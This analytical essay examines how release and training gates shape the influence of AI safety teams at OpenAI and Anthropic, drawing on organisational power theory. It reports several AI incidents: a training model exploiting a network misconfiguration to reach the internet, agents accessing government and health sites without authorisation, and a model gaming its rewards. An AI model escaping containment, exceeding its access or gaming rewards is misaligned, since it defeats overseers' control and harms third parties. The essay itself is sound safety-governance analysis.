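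On 20 September, a model in training exploited a mistake in a network setting and reached the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. The quick response suggests that the monitoring worked, but the model had still got past the network barriers that OpenAI had strengthened that summer.

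A pause in training doesn't stop a company from selling models it has already trained, but hurts it later by delaying the next one. On 29 September, probably before the 11-day pause ended, OpenAI updated the Astra system card with safety information about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model.

That same week, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases for frontier training runs. IT之家 reports that by 18 November OpenAI was using them in its own training and accepted that the extra evidence would slow its releases. OpenAI had also built a control that can halt the output of a research job's model within 35 seconds of an order.

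A safety case for training is harder to write than one for release. Testers can study a finished model before release, but a model in training keeps changing, so the developer has to argue that it will stay under control even if it learns something unexpected. That argument depends more on isolation, monitoring and the ability to stop the run than on tests of what the model can do.

Adding a training gate doesn't necessarily delay the launch further. Suppose the gate makes the hypothetical company finish its model 10 days late, so the product is ready on day 30 instead of day 20. If the safeguard team can keep working during the pause, it still finishes on day 35, and the launch date doesn't change. If the team needs the finished model before it can start, the launch moves to day 45 and the company loses another $100 million. A training gate therefore gives the company a stronger reason to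 develop safeguards that don't depend on the final version of a model.

Halting a training run also stops the work of researchers, some of whom may be doing safety research, whereas a late release mainly frustrates the people who sell the product. OpenAI tried to limit the disruption to researchers by moving its safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first.

### What caused each decision

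| Decision | Most likely main cause | What complicates this |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks | The Hugging Face breach | It was also preparing for more capable models |
| OpenAI restricts work on Astra and delays its release | The Critical threshold in its written policy | It had already tightened security after the breach |
| Anthropic suspends Fable | A government order | The order covered only foreign nationals |
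| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | Failed alignment tests | Recent incidents had made another failure more costly |
| OpenAI halts training for 11 days | A model's escape onto the internet | None obvious |

The Astra case is the strongest evidence that the written policy influenced OpenAI's actions. OpenAI introduced new restrictions within a day of deciding that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, at which the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development. The framework has no default for uncertain cases, but OpenAI acted without being sure that the model had reached that level. The Critical threshold probably mattered more for Astra's development than for its release, because a model rated only "High" would also have needed sufficient safeguards before launch.

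OpenAI might have read the same policy less strictly without the breach. The company says it first introduced strict controls on training and testing because of the breach, then strengthened them when it saw Astra's results. The breach gave it a recent example of what could happen without the safeguards the policy required.

Anthropic's policy played no part in Fable's suspension. Politico, cited by Bove, reported that Amodei had resisted the Trump administration's request to withdraw the model voluntarily. Anthropic evidently thought its safeguards were good enough. It cooperated more closely with the government afterwards, when it had commercial reasons to do so. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would worry that the government could switch off its products.

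The cause of the GPT-6.1 Astra cancellation is the hardest to establish. Jain described a general bar for safety and alignment, not a capability threshold. The written policy may still have played a part, since OpenAI counts good alignment among the safeguards needed for a model with Critical cyber abilities. Government attention is another possible cause. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies two days after the cancellation, and OpenAI may have known about it earlier. OpenAI's agents had also accessed American government websites and an Australian health database without authorisation, so the company had good reason to fear releasing a model that was worse at staying within its limits.

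OpenAI's earlier pause of its long-running model suggests that it might have held GPT-6.1 Astra back even without this scrutiny. The pause probably came before the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI had restored access to the model several weeks before 20 July. OpenAI attributed the pause to the model's behaviour rather than to a capability threshold. But the model was in limited internal use, so OpenAI gave up far less by pausing it than by cancelling a public launch.

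## What gating does to the influence and working life of safety teams

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 on the basis of its own staff's tests. Two years earlier, it had released a preview of o1 over the objections of many of its technical teams, according to a source who spoke to Kahn and colleagues. Supporters of release gates hope that companies will routinely listen to safety staff because a launch has to wait for their work. Researchers who study organisations have long asked whether people gain power when others depend on their work in this way.

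### Why some departments have more say

*A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971) traces a department's power to how an organisation divides its work, rather than to its managers' rank or personality. It argues that a department gains power if it copes with uncertainty that other departments face, is hard to replace, and is central to the organisation's work. KBManage's *Strategic Contingency* gives the example of repair engineers, who gain power by quickly fixing breakdowns that can stop several other departments from working.

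The idea came from the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who suggested that power goes to people who can control areas of uncertainty. Hickson recalls in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* that his team tested it in small breweries and packaging factories, which were easy to compare because each had the same few departments. He says the results were clear, though he was describing his own work.

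In later research, Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, questioned 54 administrators at five universities and found only partial support for a modified version of the theory. Astley and Zajac (1990), in *Beyond Dyadic Exchange*, concluded that a department's power comes from its place in the whole organisation's workflow, not from how much any two departments depend on each other. If that is right, a safety team's position in the chain of launch tasks matters more to its power than any favours it can trade with the product team.

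Clegg, in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, objected that the theory was open to an older complaint that theories of this type neglect how power works in organisations. The complaint partly applies to safety teams. Machines break down whether or not factory managers want them to, but a launch waits for a safety team only because executives adopted a rule, which they can change. The team's power therefore depends partly on those executives, who have more power than the team does.

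### Testers, builders and certifiers

The theory wasn't written with AI companies in mind, so what follows is inference. The implications differ for people who measure what a model can do, people who build safeguards, and people who certify them.

Testers determine whether the model needs safeguards at all, and so whether the hypothetical company's $150 million is at risk. How hard they are to replace depends on the task. In the 2024 interview *Nick Joseph on whether Anthropic's AI safety policy is up to the task*, Joseph said that anyone could think up a threat, write a test for it and publish both, but that people trying to draw out a model's full abilities would have more luck inside the company, where they can also train it. Testers who can draw out those abilities should have the most influence, though outside evaluators who now have access to internal models may be able to do some of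 the same work.

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, unclear and alarming test results both led to the stricter safeguards. This put testers in an awkward position, because they could save the company time and money only by finding that the model was safely below the threshold.

Builders meet all three of the theory's conditions. They determine when a launch can happen, few people have their skills, and every conversation with the model passes through the classifiers they make. However, their bargaining position depends on the schedule. If the hypothetical company's safeguards will be ready on day 35, a product manager can gain the company $20 million by lending the team enough engineers to finish two days sooner. If the team started early and will finish on day 15, the same help would not bring the launch forward.

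A safety team that prepares early can therefore look unimportant in launch week, while one that is running late gets all the help it asks for. The early team may have used its influence months before, when managers agreed to let it start. Attempts to measure a gate's effect should look at budgets and hiring long before a launch, as well as at who wins the arguments just before it.

Certifiers deal with the last uncertainty before a launch. How hard they are to replace depends on the company's rules. OpenAI's leaders can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, so the group is easy to bypass. Anthropic's policy names the Responsible Scaling Officer as one of two people who make the decision, which gives that officer a stronger position, at least on paper.

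A gate might also give safety staff more influence over resources while leaving them with little say over whether the model is safe enough to launch. The people who set up the servers are in a similar position. The launch has to wait for them, so managers will give them whatever they need to finish, but nobody expects them to say that the product shouldn't go on sale.

### Getting a whole company to run a filter

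Karnofsky gives the best account of what a gate did for safety staff. He says Anthropic needed help from many departments to make its models even moderately hard to jailbreak. Engineers had to build the classifier guards into the production systems, make them cheap enough to run, and keep everything working as the guards changed. Someone had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked and decide which customers should be exempt. Others had to make sure the cloud companies offering Claude ran the same guards.

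These people had different managers, and most were busy with something else. They also had their own opinions about what was dangerous.

Part of the Responsible Scaling Officer's job was to coordinate this work. In Karnofsky's account, the officer took part in decisions across the company that might affect the safeguards, and met regularly with people from many departments. Karnofsky reported to the officer, and teams came to him with questions about how to comply.

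The officer also had formal duties beyond approving launches. Anthropic's 2025 policy made the officer responsible for checking that major contracts were consistent with the policy and for overseeing whether the safety work had enough resources, and both duties remain in the 2026 version. A sales team that wanted to promise an important partner a version of Claude without safeguards would presumably have to persuade the officer first.

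Public reports gave safety staff another kind of influence, because colleagues knew they would have to explain any change to the safeguards. Anthropic has since made this a rule. It must follow the practices described in a Risk Report or track and report any noteworthy departure, even a temporary one. It must also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. The rule gives nobody a veto, but a manager who wants to weaken a safeguard must give a reason that the company is willing to defend.

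All of this comes from a participant, though the text of the policy supports it. It is good evidence that safety staff took part in decisions that might otherwise have been made without them, but weaker evidence that the threat of a delayed launch was the reason, since Karnofsky gives more credit to the leadership's public support for the goal.

Safety staff can use this influence when a colleague asks for an exemption, but not when someone creates one without realising it. The Next Web reports that contractors' conversations went unfiltered because of a setting meant only for internal use, which switched off logging as well as blocking. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the affected platforms. The officer's regular meetings evidently didn't reveal the problem for eleven months.

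The same report gives an example of cautious staff apparently prevailing. Anthropic published a review of its August Risk Report by one of its Claude models, which had access to internal discussions. According to that review, senior people disagreed about whether to raise the company's rating of the risk from misaligned models. Anthropic chose the higher rating, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower one. No launch depended on this decision, so it doesn't show whether cautious staff would have prevailed if one had.

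### Moving people onto safety work

A company that takes a gate seriously should add staff to the teams responsible for it. In 2024 Joseph said that 8% of Anthropic's employees worked on security, and that it also had several teams working on alignment, evaluations, and understanding how models work internally. A year later Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security and related roles. The figures may cover different jobs, and a smaller share of a larger company can still be more people, so the comparison doesn't show whether the gate led to more hiring.

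A much larger shift came in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort, directed by its security team from early April, that took precedence over other work, including research, where necessary. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

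The security team clearly had a lot of influence, but Anthropic doesn't attribute it to a release gate. The team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, because well-resourced attackers now had reason to target its models and its own staff were using far more autonomous agents. This fits Hickson's theory, since the team was dealing with a danger that affected everyone. It doesn't fit the simpler idea that safety staff need a pending launch to get attention. (The 150 engineers weren't all doing safety work either, as some of them were making the service more reliable.)

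Anthropic doubled the team behind Claude Fable 5's classifiers in the month before the model's June launch, which is better evidence for the effect of a launch condition.

Anthropic's staff could also hold up training. In February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had learned to game its rewards. One sign was that it wrote notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one. In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month while staff checked them. It removed over 10% of the tasks, and each had to be fixed and pass a new review before Anthropic could use it again.

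Before that freeze, automated monitors flagged suspicious training tasks for a person to judge, but problems were arriving faster than staff could deal with them. Anthropic found that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and approved tasks they should have stopped, which left flawed tasks in use for longer. Anthropic doesn't say why, but a large backlog can make reviewers too lenient even if nobody asks for a favourable answer.

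### Friction and turnover at OpenAI

Safety staff at OpenAI described a harder working life in 2024. Kahn and colleagues reported friction between commercial teams and the teams responsible for preventing serious harm, with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, often caught between them. She had sometimes delayed launches for safety staff, which gave them some influence, but that influence depended on her support, and she left the company that September.

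Two former employees criticised OpenAI publicly under their own names. William Saunders, a research engineer who resigned in February 2024, had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates, according to the Washington Post article reprinted in the Sun Journal. Jan Leike resigned in May, days after the GPT-4o launch, and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic.

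Leike had co-led the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's launches didn't have to wait for this research. According to the newsletter Obsolete, which cites Fortune, the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it. OpenAI disbanded the team that May. OpenAI did need the Preparedness team's tests before a launch, and a representative of that team said it had the full support of top executives.

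That contrast is what Hickson's theory would lead one to expect, but there were other reasons for Superalignment's troubles. Its other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had voted to remove Altman as chief executive six months earlier and never returned to work. Preparedness also went through two heads in quick succession. These are some of the changes that Obsolete and Kahn and colleagues reported:

| Person | Safety role at OpenAI | What happened | Reason given |
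|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Co-leader of Superalignment | Resigned, May 2024 | Products had taken priority over safety |
| Aleksander Mądry | Head of Preparedness | Moved to work on AI reasoning, July 2024 | No public announcement |
| John Schulman | Leader of alignment work | Left for Anthropic, August 2024 | Wanted to do safety research and hands-on technical work |
| Miles Brundage | Senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI | Resigned, October 2024 | Limits on what he could publish, among others |
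| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Head of Preparedness after Mądry | Moved to a healthcare team, around March 2025 | Wanted to go back to building things |

These people didn't all leave for the same reason, and Candela sounded delighted with his new job. OpenAI said he had been closely involved in preparing the new version of the framework. But one former senior employee found Mądry's reassignment especially alarming, and told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". If so, the launch condition had given one manager power but his colleagues little.

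By April 2025 OpenAI had divided the Preparedness work among several teams and put the Safety Advisory Group in charge of governance. A spokesperson said the group's chair, Sandhini Agarwal, was responsible for all decisions about which safeguards were necessary. This probably gave the people who certify safeguards more influence relative to those who test models, because a single group now made the judgements while the testers no longer had a single leader to represent them.

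Colleagues are unlikely to make room for a safety requirement they have never heard of. Another former employee complained of never being able to tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it, because the company kept its safety procedures so separate from each other. Karnofsky, by contrast, thinks Anthropic's policy worked because everybody there knew about it.

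The mix of staff was changing too. Kahn and colleagues reported that nearly half of OpenAI's safety researchers had resigned in the six months to October 2024. In roughly the ten months before that article, the company had grown from fewer than 800 employees to almost 1,800, and many of the new hires worked in product management, sales and other commercial jobs. Some employees welcomed the departures, hoping for fewer conflicts without colleagues they considered too worried about safety to release anything. OpenAI disagreed with many of the article's descriptions and attributed some of the strain to its rapid growth.

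By late 2026 safety staff seemed to have more influence. OpenAI had paused training runs, cancelled a flagship model, and sent its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, to explain the cancellation. The Hugging Face breach could account for much of this, because it gave executives a reason to listen to safety staff. The formal arrangements had changed less. OpenAI's 2025 framework, which let the company's leaders overrule their safety advisers, was still in force in September.

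### A resignation at Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, announced on 9 February 2026 that he was leaving. He was the first author of the paper on Constitutional Classifiers, so his research had helped Anthropic meet the ASL-3 standard and launch Claude Opus 4. He would therefore be among the people most likely to gain influence and job satisfaction from making safeguards a condition of release.

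Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research wrote in his farewell letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, including within the organisation, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most" (The Decoder, *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*). The Decoder connects this to Anthropic's growing need for money, and mentions the company's acceptance of investment from authoritarian regimes and its work with the US Department of Defense.

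Sharma didn't make that connection in the passage quoted. NE Herald's *'World in peril'* notes that he cited no specific incidents or decisions, and he said he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society. NDTV calls the letter "rather cryptic" and reports that commentators took it to mean that he left over compromises on safety. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 only days earlier, which encouraged that interpretation.

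His letter is first-hand evidence that a senior safeguards researcher felt under pressure at a company with a release gate. It doesn't show that the pressure came from a launch, or that anyone asked him to approve something he thought unsafe. One of his last projects was about whether AI assistants might "make us less human", which Anthropic's capability thresholds don't cover. A gate can make a researcher's work on weapons filters essential to the company without increasing the company's interest in his other concerns.

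### What safety staff give up

Karnofsky worries that policies like Anthropic's create a lot of work, and that much of it falls on employees who already care about safety. They may have to spend their time on compliance instead of the work they think matters most.

Safeguard work takes up more of a safety team's time as launches become more frequent. Suppose the hypothetical company has 40 safety researchers, and 20 of them work on safeguards for 35 days before each launch. This work takes 29% of the group's time if the company launches a model every 60 days, and 44% if it launches one every 40 days. Automated red-teaming and reusable safeguards would lower these figures. No company has published its actual figures, so the size of the diversion is unknown.

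Work that isn't required for a launch can lose out to work that is, even if nobody cancels it. A manager choosing between a study of how models develop hidden goals and a filter due in three weeks will probably choose the filter. Anthropic now tries to protect some of this work by including it in its public goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says many of the goals require departments to work together, and the company's policy accepts that they may conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Anthropic had started long-shot projects by April 2026, which shows that such research can survive alongside launch work, but doesn't show how many people are assigned to it.

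Safety staff may also be blamed for other people's delays. In the hypothetical company's schedule, the launch is already five days late when certification begins, but colleagues with a finished product then spend ten days waiting for the certifiers. Some OpenAI employees were glad when cautious colleagues left, which shows that this kind of resentment exists. The published accounts don't describe anyone losing a job or a promotion for holding up a particular launch.

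A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that some staff had also vouched for the policy in person. When Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, those employees had to explain a decision that most of them hadn't made. Staff who defend a gate can lose some credibility if the company later removes it, and outsiders or colleagues might then be less willing to trust them the next time they ask.

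Finally, a certifier's bargaining power may not last. Newcastle University's *Strategic Contingencies Theory* attributes power to the ability to deal with an organisation's critical problems, so power should shift when those problems change. Before a launch, the problem is getting the safeguards approved. Afterwards, it is more likely to be customers complaining about refused requests, which gives more bargaining power to the people who want weaker filters.

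Several things can slow this loss of influence. Anthropic has to explain later changes in its Risk Reports, and the next model will need safeguards too. Its 2025 policy also required the chief executive and the officer to reapprove the ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year. But refusing approval then is harder than refusing it before a launch, because the hypothetical company would have to withdraw a product that people already use and would lose $10 million a day until the repairs were finished.
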